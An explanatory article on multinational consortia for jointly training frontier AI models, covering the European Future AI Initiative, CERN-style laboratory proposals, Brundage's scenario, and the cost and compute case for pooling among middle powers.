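# Multinational consortia for jointly developing frontier AI

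## Joint development and joint regulation

In a multinational consortium for frontier AI, several states jointly train the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, instead of leaving the work to private companies or one government. Advocates have proposed designs modelled on CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), the satellite operator Intelsat, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Other writers want states to agree on rules for AI developers without building models themselves. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint laboratory with the European Commission, called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency (the Élysée) published the announcement as *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026).

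### What training takes, and who does it

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights step by step while processing huge amounts of text, images and other data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms here are the code that sets the model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the computing power for training and running models. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, connected in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Skilled people have to supply and combine these inputs. Performance improves fairly predictably as developers add compute, which is why they keep buying more.

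Anyone with access can copy data, code or finished weights, but chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues list both a joint AI megaproject, for which states would pool chips, and compute caps, which limit the compute anyone may use to train a model, among the things governments could do with control over chips. A consortium is in an awkward position because it needs chips that are hard to get, and the model it trains on them is easy to steal.

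At the end of 2026, a few US companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The frontier moves quickly, so a place on it does not last. In September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Google's new model at 53 on its index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's previous model of that class, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30, and newer models have come out since September. A laboratory that opens next year has to aim for the level the leaders will have reached by then. Headcount is probably not the main obstacle, since Hyperdimensional's commentary *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts the staff of each leading US laboratory in the single-digit thousands.

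AI now does part of the research that produces better AI, which could make a small lead matter more. A company can use its best model to develop the next one before anyone outside has access to it, and Mink's *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* argues that early access and large budgets for running models could make an advantage grow. If the newest model doubles the speed of research and a rival gets an equally good one six months later, the leader does a year's worth of work at the old pace in those six months, while the rival does half a year's. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in completed research has doubled. The two companies that reported on this in 2026 differ on the size of the effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, said that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their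 own) were meaningfully speeding up the company's research, though overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity. By October the agents were completing 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration, with some components automated and humans still involved, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Both findings can be true, because a laboratory can hand over half of its short tasks and still wait on the other half. But the size of the effect is uncertain even within Google DeepMind, whose chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later called AI's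 help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Governments without a frontier AI company may want a share in frontier development to reduce their dependence on foreign providers, pool resources and catch up while they can. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the European laboratory as part of an effort to rely less on US and Chinese providers. EFAI's founders argue that no single European country or company can assemble the computing power, capital, data and talent, and that the research they propose is too slow to pay off for venture capital and too demanding for universities. In Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), an EU envoy said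 Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up.

Poorer countries have a somewhat different complaint. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that private developers may build systems that work badly in some languages, price them out of reach, or refuse the deep access that others need to adapt them. They add that accidents and misuse cross borders, so no country's own laws can fully protect it from models trained elsewhere. This last point supports joint regulation at least as well as joint development.

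### Two definitions

A joint-development consortium is an organisation through which several states fund, govern and carry out the training of AI models. Doing all three distinguishes these states from donors or investors, which only pay, and from regulators, which only supervise.

A regulatory club is a group of states that agree on rules for AI developers and enforce them, without building models together. A declaration of principles does not qualify, since nobody enforces it. The club does not need to include every country.

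The same states could both develop and regulate AI jointly, and one effort could support the other. For instance, Ho and colleagues suggest that access to a jointly held model could reward countries for accepting stricter regulation.

Their paper is the most useful guide to the cases between the two definitions. Four of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which is relevant to its discussion of buying access from existing developers. The paper first divides eight functions that international bodies might perform into two groups. The first group covers research and diffusion: safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The second covers rulemaking and enforcement: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper then combines these functions into four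 model institutions.

| Institution | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish an expert position on opportunities and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little settled science; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The International Atomic Energy Agency; the International Civil Aviation Organization | Persuading states to take part; keeping up with the technology |
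| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the international nuclear fuel bank | Spreading technology that also has dangerous uses |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct large-scale technical research on making AI safe | CERN; the fusion project ITER | Getting access to models; drawing safety researchers away from developers |

A regulatory club most closely resembles the Governance Organization, differing mainly in membership. Ho and colleagues think it may be important for the rules to reach all countries, especially those with frontier companies, but they expect that like-minded states may form clubs first. A small group decides faster, but it may find it harder to bring in other countries later because they had no part in writing the rules.

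Neither the Collaborative nor the Safety Project has to be a joint-development consortium. A Collaborative meets the definition only if it trains its own models. It could instead contract for access to models that companies have already trained, much as Gavi negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines from manufacturers. The Safety Project would have plenty of compute and engineers, but it would get its advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. The paper applies the comparison with CERN to safety research, whereas other proposals apply it to laboratories that would train frontier models themselves.

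The paper gives joint development only lukewarm support. In a table that matches functions to goals, developing frontier AI gets a "maybe" for spreading the benefits, for safety and for easing geopolitical tension, and a "no" for harmonising regulation. Setting standards gets a "yes" for both safety and harmonisation. There is good reason to hesitate about joint development, because a Collaborative strong enough to affect the balance between states would hold systems that are dangerous to spread, and many of its members would have joined to obtain them.

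### Five choices that distinguish one consortium from another

Two bodies could both meet the definition and have almost nothing else in common, depending on how their founders decide five questions.

A consortium's needs depend first on its purpose. One that aims to catch up with the leaders needs models close to the frontier and the chips to train them. One for safety research can manage with less. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can develop some tests with only an ordinary customer's access, and that work on a model's inner mechanisms needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the latest model.

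A broad membership makes it easier to claim that the consortium acts for more than a few rich countries, but it also puts sensitive technology within reach of more governments, some of which may want it for military use. Ho and colleagues consider excluding such states, or admitting only those that have accepted common rules.

Founders must also decide whether others may keep training rival models. If they allow it, the consortium is one more competitor, and its influence depends on how good its models are. The alternative is a training monopoly, in which only the consortium may train models above a set level. A monopoly needs the enforcement powers of a regulatory club as well as its own laboratory, because someone has to find and stop unauthorised training.

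A consortium also has to decide what to publish. Publishing everything gives its results to rivals as well as everyone else, while secrecy protects its lead but requires outsiders to trust it. It can also publish only some of its results. Ho and colleagues propose that an AI Safety Project publish its safety-related results, while its members jointly own the commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

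The last choice is who owns the models, which in practice means who holds the weights, who may run them and who receives the income. If every member gets a copy, the member with the weakest security determines how safe the weights are. If there is a single copy, the state that hosts the staff and data centres has physical control of it, whatever the treaty provides.

These choices constrain one another. A consortium that publishes its weights cannot sell exclusive access to them or keep them from non-members, so publishing largely settles the question of ownership. EFAI, for example, combines seven founding states, a non-profit laboratory, and a commitment to open science, alongside continued support for Europe's existing AI companies.

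### Three hard cases

If ten countries buy a supercomputer together and each uses a tenth of its hours for its own projects, they are sharing infrastructure, not forming a joint-development consortium. They fund and govern the machine jointly, but no training run belongs to all of them. The EU's planned "gigafactories" (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026) would also be shared infrastructure if each user trains its own models there. The ten countries would become a joint-development consortium if they gave their hours to one team that trained models for all of them. EFAI is closer to this arrangement, since the participating countries plan to support a single laboratory with 100 million hours of chip time a year from public computing centres.

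A joint institute, run by several governments, that only tests models is harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute, a national body of this kind, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A joint institute is not a consortium, however much compute it owns, because it trains no frontier models. Whether it belongs to a regulatory club depends on what happens when a model fails a test. If developers are free to ignore the result, the institute's work counts as safety research in Ho and colleagues' scheme. If the member states have agreed to keep failed models off their markets, the test is used to monitor compliance, and the institute is part of a club.

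The third case is a private company in which several governments own shares. Whether it is a joint-development consortium depends on whether those governments can direct it together. If four states hold 60% between them and a treaty binds them to vote together, they can decide what the company trains and who may use it, so the company is a joint-development consortium whatever its legal form. Four states that own 10% each and have no agreement among themselves are only investors. Other arrangements fall in between, such as a joint veto over foreign sales. This is closer to regulation than to development, because the governments can block sales but can't direct the company's work.

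EFAI raises the same question from the other direction, because much of its money is private. Founding partners including Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, and the US chip designer AMD have committed €800 million over five years. Private funding does not disqualify EFAI as a multinational consortium, provided the states keep the final say. The founders' plan to use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, an EU legal form for joint projects of several member states, suggests that the states will keep it. It is less clear whether EFAI will do frontier work. Telecompaper describes it as a laboratory for frontier models, but the founders speak of going beyond large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems. They may be pursuing a different method, in which case EFAI could be a genuine consortium for years without training anything that competes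 with the American models.

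## An open laboratory on the model of CERN

European governments set up CERN in 1954 because particle physics needed machines that none of them could pay for alone. Advocates of a "CERN for AI" argue that frontier AI has reached the same point. Most of their designs copy CERN's pooled funding but change several of its rules.

### CERN's rules

CERN took about five years to get from a proposal to a legal body. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces the main documents: a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949, a UNESCO resolution in 1950, an agreement in 1952 that created a planning council, and the treaty of July 1953. That treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), came into force in September 1954, and the members amended it in 1971.

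Every three years, CERN's Council, where all member states sit, sets each member's share of the budget based on its average net national income over the latest three years for which figures are available. The Council can cap a rich member's contribution and reduce a poor one's. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment the others have already bought, which lowers their contributions. Candidates for membership can pay less at first. Under CERN's 2011 scale, Romania was to pay 35% of its full contribution as a candidate.

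Each state has one vote, however much it pays. The Council's default is a simple majority, which is how the London think tank Chatham House describes its decisions, but some decisions need more support. The budget needs two-thirds of the states voting. New programmes, the contribution scale and the choice of Director-General need two-thirds of all members, and a new state can join only if every member agrees. A state can usually stay out of a programme as long as it takes part in at least one of the basic ones. It then pays nothing towards the programme it stays out of and has no say in how that programme is run.

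CERN may do no work for military purposes, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These two rules support each other. If everyone can read the laboratory's results, nobody needs to worry that it is secretly helping a neighbour's army, and an army gains little from results that its rivals can read too. States may still withhold their own information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

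### Four projects with one name

"CERN for AI" can mean a computing centre, a laboratory for public goods, a safety institute or a frontier developer. The computing centre is closest to CERN itself, which builds accelerators that physicists from many universities come to use. An AI version would buy chips and give researchers time on them. It could keep all of CERN's rules, but it would be shared infrastructure, not a joint-development consortium.

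A laboratory for public goods would train models for purposes such as clean energy or medical research. It could also keep CERN's rules on openness, at least while it stuck to problems that companies neglect, because publishing a model for diagnosing a rare tropical disease, for example, would not cost anyone much money.

Chatham House examines the safety institute version. Such an institute could produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as shared reliability tests, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases. However, like Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, it would need access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the developers. It would also learn of new developments late, which might make it a less attractive place to work. If researchers had to copy a model to test it, the extra copy could be stolen. Laboratory tests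 will also miss some harms because they appear only when people use a system for a particular purpose.

Chatham House also worries that large technology firms could capture such an institute, though it thinks a council of many states, like CERN's, would make this harder. Dependence on companies looks like the more serious problem, and the council's voting rules can't fix it. While CERN owns its accelerators, a safety institute would have to borrow the systems it studies from firms that may not like the findings.

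The frontier developer would train the most capable models itself, for civilian use. It is the only one of the four that tries to change who leads the field, and it departs furthest from CERN's rules. One variant, proposed by the researcher Haydn Belfield, would also give the laboratory a monopoly on training.

### Brundage's scenario

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, describes a civilian project that starts small and gradually becomes the world's leading AI developer. He presents it as one scenario among many and isn't sure it is the right plan.

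He has three reasons for wanting it. First, advanced AI puts everyone at risk, so everyone should share in the benefits, and the developer should answer to more people than its shareholders or one country's citizens. Second, each of the best security engineers and safety researchers can at present help only one company. Third, a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down when it found a safety problem, which is difficult for a company whose competitors are close behind.

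The plan has four steps, which Brundage expects to overlap. He summarizes them as "5-4-5", meaning level 5 security for model weights, then level 4 safety, then level 5 capabilities. Each level is the highest on its scale.

The partners begin with secure chips and data centres. According to Brundage, today's AI data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure. Some chips have a protected area that is hard to steal from, but it is too small for a full-sized model. Single companies lack the bargaining power to make chipmakers improve their chips, so governments would have to press them. The partners could also develop location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers for chips, and build joint sites where companies share guards and a power supply but keep their own hardware. They might divide up their algorithmic secrets so that one leaker could reveal only some of them. This step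 succeeds when nobody can remove a model's weights without a visible series of decisions involving many people.

In the next step, the partners would work on safety together. Companies would attack each other's models to find weaknesses, which they rarely do now, and would run many AI systems as safety researchers under human supervision. Outside scientists would study the inner workings of the best models, on site or through special interfaces, without receiving the weights. The partners would also agree on rules for building more capable models and hold a public debate about acceptable risk. Brundage asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable to reach the next level of capability.

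The partners would pool compute, engineers and algorithmic secrets only after this, to build systems well beyond human ability. Brundage expects progress to speed up at this point. No company has most of the relevant compute, and companies' discoveries often surprise their competitors, which suggests that each knows things the others don't. The partners would stop at set milestones to test what they had built.

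Distribution comes last. The project could apply its best model directly to hard scientific problems, give the whole world limited remote access to it, and place weaker models in secure data centres abroad. It could also publish the weights of some models, though it could not withdraw them afterwards. Brundage leaves open which results would be free and which the companies could sell.

The order makes sense, since there is little point in building a powerful model that someone will steal. But the first two steps do nothing to stop the race between companies, and Brundage doesn't intend them to. The project would therefore gain only in the third step the lead that gives it time for safety work, and by then the partners should have done much of that work. Brundage answers that the project could still slow down then, as long as outsiders remained far enough behind.

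He wants the United States to lead from the beginning, with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and countries that matter to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Some partnership with the EU also seems important to him, and China could not be left out for long. One company might start by committing 1% of its compute. A second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on. Contracts could be written to take effect only once enough others had signed.

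Brundage thinks that with good design no single round would expose anyone to a major risk. This seems optimistic. A company that gives up 1% of its compute can still compete on its own, but at some point a partner has to hand over so much that it no longer can, and that step is a big risk even if the earlier ones were small.

Brundage wants to centralise the technology but spread the power over it, with riskier decisions requiring wider consent. However, a state with a secret project of its own might vote to delay the joint one while it caught up, so he suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no national or commercial stake.

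He admits that the project could turn into an ineffective bureaucracy, and his main remedy is to leave as much as possible to existing companies. He would counter rogue projects with surveillance, pooled compute, and the project's ability to absorb ideas from everywhere while letting few out. He is least sure about military uses. States might negotiate separate limits on military AI, or the project might develop defensive systems after all, which CERN's rules would not allow.

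Critics could also point to the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Brundage accepts that his plan might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences. Private companies created frontier AI, whereas governments created the bomb. And only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine essential to producing advanced chips, while North Korea built nuclear weapons on a small budget. The second difference makes enforcement easier, but it doesn't give the leading states a reason to agree.

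### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, set out the most detailed European plan in two reports. One of them, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), estimates what a European laboratory would cost over three years.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at about €65,000 each |
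| Network equipment | €5 billion | A mark-up on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | Chips in use 80% of the time |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

Juijn and colleagues chose the number of chips to match the leading companies by 2026. All the chips would sit on at most five campuses, because they have to exchange data at high speed during a training run. Spreading them across every member country would please more governments but waste the money. Most of the researchers would work at one separate site. Juijn and colleagues argue that a smaller budget would be riskier, since users go to the best models and a second-rate one might earn almost nothing.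 If the project failed, it could rent out its chips.

The proposed laboratory would run three to ten programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematical guarantees on their behaviour, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. The programmes would share the goal of trustworthy AI.

The second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), deals with how to run the institution. Its research structure is based less on CERN than on ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that built the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives programme directors money and wide freedom to pursue one ambitious goal. In the European version, a director would spend three months refining a plan with independent experts. If the leadership approved it, the programme would run for five to seven years, and the laboratory would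 then publish the results, license them or, rarely, sell products itself. At least a quarter of all resources would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable.

Partner universities and companies across Europe would do most of the open research, coordinated by the director. Sensitive work, and work that needs a close-knit team, would stay in-house. This arrangement would also help politically, because many countries could host some research without breaking up the central team.

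The laboratory would publish its models at first. As they became more dangerous, it would license the weights to vetted firms, and it would offer only remote access to the most dangerous models. Juijn and colleagues would protect sensitive work at levels 3 to 4 on RAND's five-level security scale, which Brundage also uses. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, but not their top-priority ones. Brundage wants level 5 before anyone pools capabilities. The European plan allows for level 5 later, so for some years its best models could be vulnerable to theft by the states most interested in them.

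A board of national representatives would appoint the executive director and make major strategic decisions. The weight of each country's vote would depend partly on how much it had invested, and the European Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. Two boards of independent experts would advise, one on the laboratory's mission and the other on building and releasing larger models. Companies could give advice but would not take part in decisions.

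The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in the less sensitive programmes. The board could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting this up as a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research with governments and companies. It can mix public and private money, do commercial work, set its own salaries and admit countries outside the EU. They argue that a treaty organisation like CERN would take too long to create. Their main evidence is EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, which began operating ten months after the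 Commission proposed it.

EuroHPC shows only that the EU can create a legal entity quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues themselves cite the EU's auditors, whose report for 2023 found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff five years after the proposal and had great trouble recruiting. The AI laboratory would need 3,000 staff. They blame hiring rules that EuroHPC imposed on itself, and a new body could avoid those rules.

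They also call CERN a model of stable funding, saying that its members commit for at least seven years. But that seven-year period began when the CERN Convention entered into force, and it ended in 1961. A member that gives notice today can leave at the end of the following financial year, unless the Council has set a minimum period for a programme the member has joined. CERN's funding has lasted because its members wanted to stay, and an AI laboratory could not secure the same willingness by copying the clause.

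### The Frontier AI Initiative

France, Germany and the European Commission later announced a smaller step in this direction, a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative with public and private backing. They aimed to make it the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* welcomes the plan, partly because a non-profit could try methods that companies avoid and would be under less pressure to release models early. The non-profit would hand over its projects once they were mature enough to attract private investors.

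The Centre asks the founders to narrow their broad goal to a specific mission, building models that people can understand and control, and to let money and compute move to the most promising projects regardless of nationality. It also wants strong security, a leader with both technical and political skill, and an end to decisions by consensus. EFAI, launched in December 2026, has the same three parties among its founders.

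### What AI doesn't share with particle physics

Neither of the two detailed designs keeps CERN's rules intact.

| CERN's rule | Brundage's scenario | The Centre's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Members pay according to income | Companies and states commit compute in rounds | EU, national and private money, with perhaps more from host countries |
| One state, one vote | Undecided; wider consent for riskier decisions | Votes partly weighted by investment |
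| No military work | Kept, with doubts | No ban; in-house teams for work with military uses |
| Results published | Open about safety and decisions; secret weights and some secret algorithms | Open by default; sensitive work closed |

The changes follow from differences between the two fields. High fixed costs are the only feature they clearly share, and even these work differently. An accelerator can serve for decades, but Petropoulos and colleagues note that AI chips last about four years on average, so members would have to keep paying to replace them. Private companies were never going to build CERN's accelerators, whereas they are already paying for frontier AI. Most countries cannot afford to build it alone, but the United States can, so the country Brundage's plan most needs has the least reason to join.

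Particle physics also has little direct commercial value. States could split the cost according to national income and publish everything because nobody expected to sell the results. The World Wide Web, which came out of CERN in 1989, is an exception, and Juijn and colleagues cite it to show what a public laboratory can do for an economy. They also complain that Europeans helped create the internet but most of the gains went elsewhere. CERN's publication rule tends to have that effect, because results that everyone can use give the members no special advantage. A laboratory meant to build up Europe's own AI industry has to withhold some results. Its members will then argue about who gets the income, and those that paid most will want more votes.

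The third difference is trade secrets. Physicists compete to make discoveries but publish them, while AI companies keep much of what they know about training to themselves. A new laboratory would therefore start behind even with plenty of chips. Juijn and colleagues accept this, which is why they would bet on neglected methods. Petropoulos and colleagues add that the richest developer need not win, since the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources. That is a fair argument for trying, but DeepSeek's success is better evidence that a newcomer can get close to the lead than that it can take it. Brundage would bring the companies in, secrets included, which would work much better if they agreed to join.

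### Speed

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a warning. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006 and expected to switch it on about ten years later. In 2024 the project's managers presented a new schedule, with research operations starting in 2034 and experiments using its full fusion fuel in 2039. The change would add about €5 billion to a budget that had already grown well beyond the original estimate.

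Some of ITER's delay came from the difficulty of building a new kind of machine. But its members also supply much of the machine as finished components, partly to give their own industries work, and one country's late or faulty part can hold up all the others. An AI consortium could repeat this mistake if every member insisted on a data centre or a contract for its own companies.

Chatham House gives the best technical reply. Large scientific projects often run late, and CERN's Large Hadron Collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade, but AI chips and servers are standard units. A laboratory can start work with the first few thousand and add more later, whereas a fusion reactor can't run until it is complete. The Centre's limit of five campuses addresses part of the political problem. Brundage goes further by starting with companies that already have chips and staff,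 so his project could do useful work before new buildings are ready.

These replies make another ITER unlikely, but a much shorter delay could still cause a frontier laboratory to fail. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a laboratory that opened two years late would face training costs about twelve times what it had planned for. A delay would do much less harm to a computing centre for researchers or a laboratory for medical models, because their usefulness doesn't depend on matching the leaders.

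Europe's progress on this point has not been encouraging so far. The founders of the Frontier AI Initiative planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre expected it to train models at the EU's planned gigafactories, but Euronews reported that the EU did not open its call for them until the end of July. Telecompaper reports that EFAI should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

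## Pooling among countries without a frontier developer

The founders of EFAI are middle powers, meaning countries with money, talent or a place in the chip supply chain but no company at the AI frontier. Unlike the United States, they can't rely on their own companies to build a frontier model, so they have more to gain from pooling. They could also start without the United States, whose participation Brundage's plan requires. Their case rests on three claims: the United States can cut off access to its models, no middle power can afford frontier development alone, and several could afford it together.

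*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in detail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, published the paper, whose 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues think middle powers must choose between dependency and weakness unless they can train competitive models themselves. If they build their economies and public services on American or Chinese models, they become dependent. The supplying country can copy sensitive data, degrade the service, impose worse terms or keep the best models for itself, and the models will reflect values that someone else chose. If they avoid this by using little advanced AI, they become weaker, falling behind in productivity, science and defence.

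*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, written by a group of independent experts between May and September 2026, similarly warns that even if the world avoids the dangers of powerful AI, the wealth and strategic leverage it generates will by default concentrate outside Europe.

A country can depend on foreign models for some things and not others, so the dilemma is less stark than it sounds. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a private firm can change suppliers, whereas citizens can't choose a different tax office or health service if their government's AI fails. A government could use American models for most office work and keep its own AI for hospitals, taxation and defence. That would cost far less than a frontier laboratory, and much of the disagreement about pooling is over whether it would be enough.

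### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

US government actions in June 2026 tested the claim about access. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

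The episode shows that the US government can use existing powers to remove a leading American model from the market. It also weakens the common reply that competition among American developers protects their foreign customers. A customer unhappy with Anthropic's prices can switch to OpenAI, but both companies are subject to the same government.

The order is weaker evidence for the worst form of dependency, in which a government cuts off a particular country to extract concessions, because it was addressed to a company and lasted 19 days. A customer who could switch to an older model during that time would have lost little beyond some quality. An interruption of this length is a good reason to keep a second-best model ready. Only a long or permanent cut-off would justify building a frontier model, because the gap between the fallback and the frontier would then have time to grow.

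A consortium of middle powers would also be exposed to export controls through its hardware. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that getting enough computing power in practice means using American GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. But a cut-off of new chips takes effect much more slowly than the loss of a closed model, which customers reach over the internet and lose as soon as the developer turns it off. A chip already installed in a Finnish data centre keeps working for about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, and downloaded model weights keep working as long as there are chips to run them. A consortium that lost its supply of new chips would fall behind, but it would have time to negotiate while its members' hospitals kept using their models.

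### What the frontier costs

The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. If ten countries split a $5 billion training run equally, each pays $500 million and gets the whole model. The cost of running the model grows with use, so each country can pay for its own use.

Abecassis and colleagues project these costs to 2028:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
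|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projection for training runs starts from an estimated $480 million for Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI, and multiplies it by 2.4 each year, the average growth from 2016 to 2024. The projection for clusters, the groups of connected chips used for these runs, multiplies costs by 1.9 each year. Neither projection includes staff costs. The results depend heavily on the growth rate. If run costs instead grew by a factor of 3.5 each year, the rate the Centre for Future Generations estimates for the cost of developing a frontier model, a 2028 run would cost about $21 billion. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5 to 10 billion by 2026, several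 times their own figure for that year.

They conclude that a frontier programme is arguably too expensive for any single middle power, short of wartime levels of spending. Their projections don't quite show this. Germany's economy produces about $5 trillion a year, so the 2028 cluster would take roughly 0.4% of one year's output. But a frontier laboratory also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and the next cluster. The accounts of existing laboratories make the claim more plausible. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $21 billion in three months. A year at that rate would take 1.7% of Germany's output, close to the 2% that NATO for years asked its members to spend on defence. OpenAI's revenue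 covers about half of its spending, but a new laboratory would have no customers at first.

The seven founders of EFAI together produce nearly $14 trillion a year, and the same spending would be about 0.6% of that. The arithmetic therefore also supports the third claim, that they could pay for it together, but it doesn't show that they will.

### Pooling compute, talent and data

The Oxford plan begins with compute. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. Pooling their compute would have given those six countries about 7% of the American total. Epoch AI, the research group that collected these numbers, doesn't know of every cluster, so the ratios are more reliable than the totals.

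The plan therefore relied on computing capacity that did not yet exist. Abecassis and colleagues counted on Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 GPUs, a French machine due in 2026, and above all five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Under the plan, the partnership could begin by renting additional chips but should use as little foreign-owned compute as possible, because the owner could cut off access or tamper with the model.

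Some training could run across several countries' data centres at once. Abecassis and colleagues describe French and British work on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares changes to the model instead of the data. This would suit hospitals and governments that are not allowed to send their records abroad. It is less suited to frontier training because the chips in a large run must constantly exchange results. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated compute will keep some advantage, and they propose a few core sites, fewer than one per member.

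According to the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of them with good salaries, plenty of compute and a public mission. But the figure is a poor guide to how many would come. It would include a researcher who left India at 22 and has worked in California ever since, as well as an American who teaches in Toronto. It is based on Google Scholar's list of people who label their field as machine learning, and citations build up over decades, so the list favours senior academics over the engineers who run large training jobs today. Abecassis and colleagues also suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite its compute and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. That should worry a consortium, because Meta could outbid almost any public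 laboratory for staff.

Pooling data would help less than pooling compute, since most training data are already public. The expensive data are those that doctors, lawyers and other experts write or label for training, and members could share that cost. They could also contribute records that no American company has, and might persuade their own industries to do the same in return for preferential access to the models.

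### Shared pre-training, cheaper methods and reliable AI

Developers first pre-train a large model to predict huge amounts of text and other data, which produces a general base model. Post-training then adapts it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Abecassis and colleagues propose that the partnership do the pre-training once and license the base model to companies in the member countries, which would do their own post-training and build products. Five countries that each spend $1 billion on a national champion get five similar models, whereas by pooling the money they can train one much larger model and still have their companies compete on what they build with it. This avoids paying for pre-training five times, but post-training has also become a substantial expense, and part of the leading models' advantage comes from it. If the partnership shared only the base model, each company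 would have to catch up in post-training on its own.

The plan recommends many small exploratory projects and a few large ones. It favors methods that might succeed without the most compute, since middle powers are not expected to match American spending. Abecassis and colleagues think further progress in reasoning, for example, may need new algorithms as well as more chips. Besides DeepSeek, they cite the French company Mistral, which also came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

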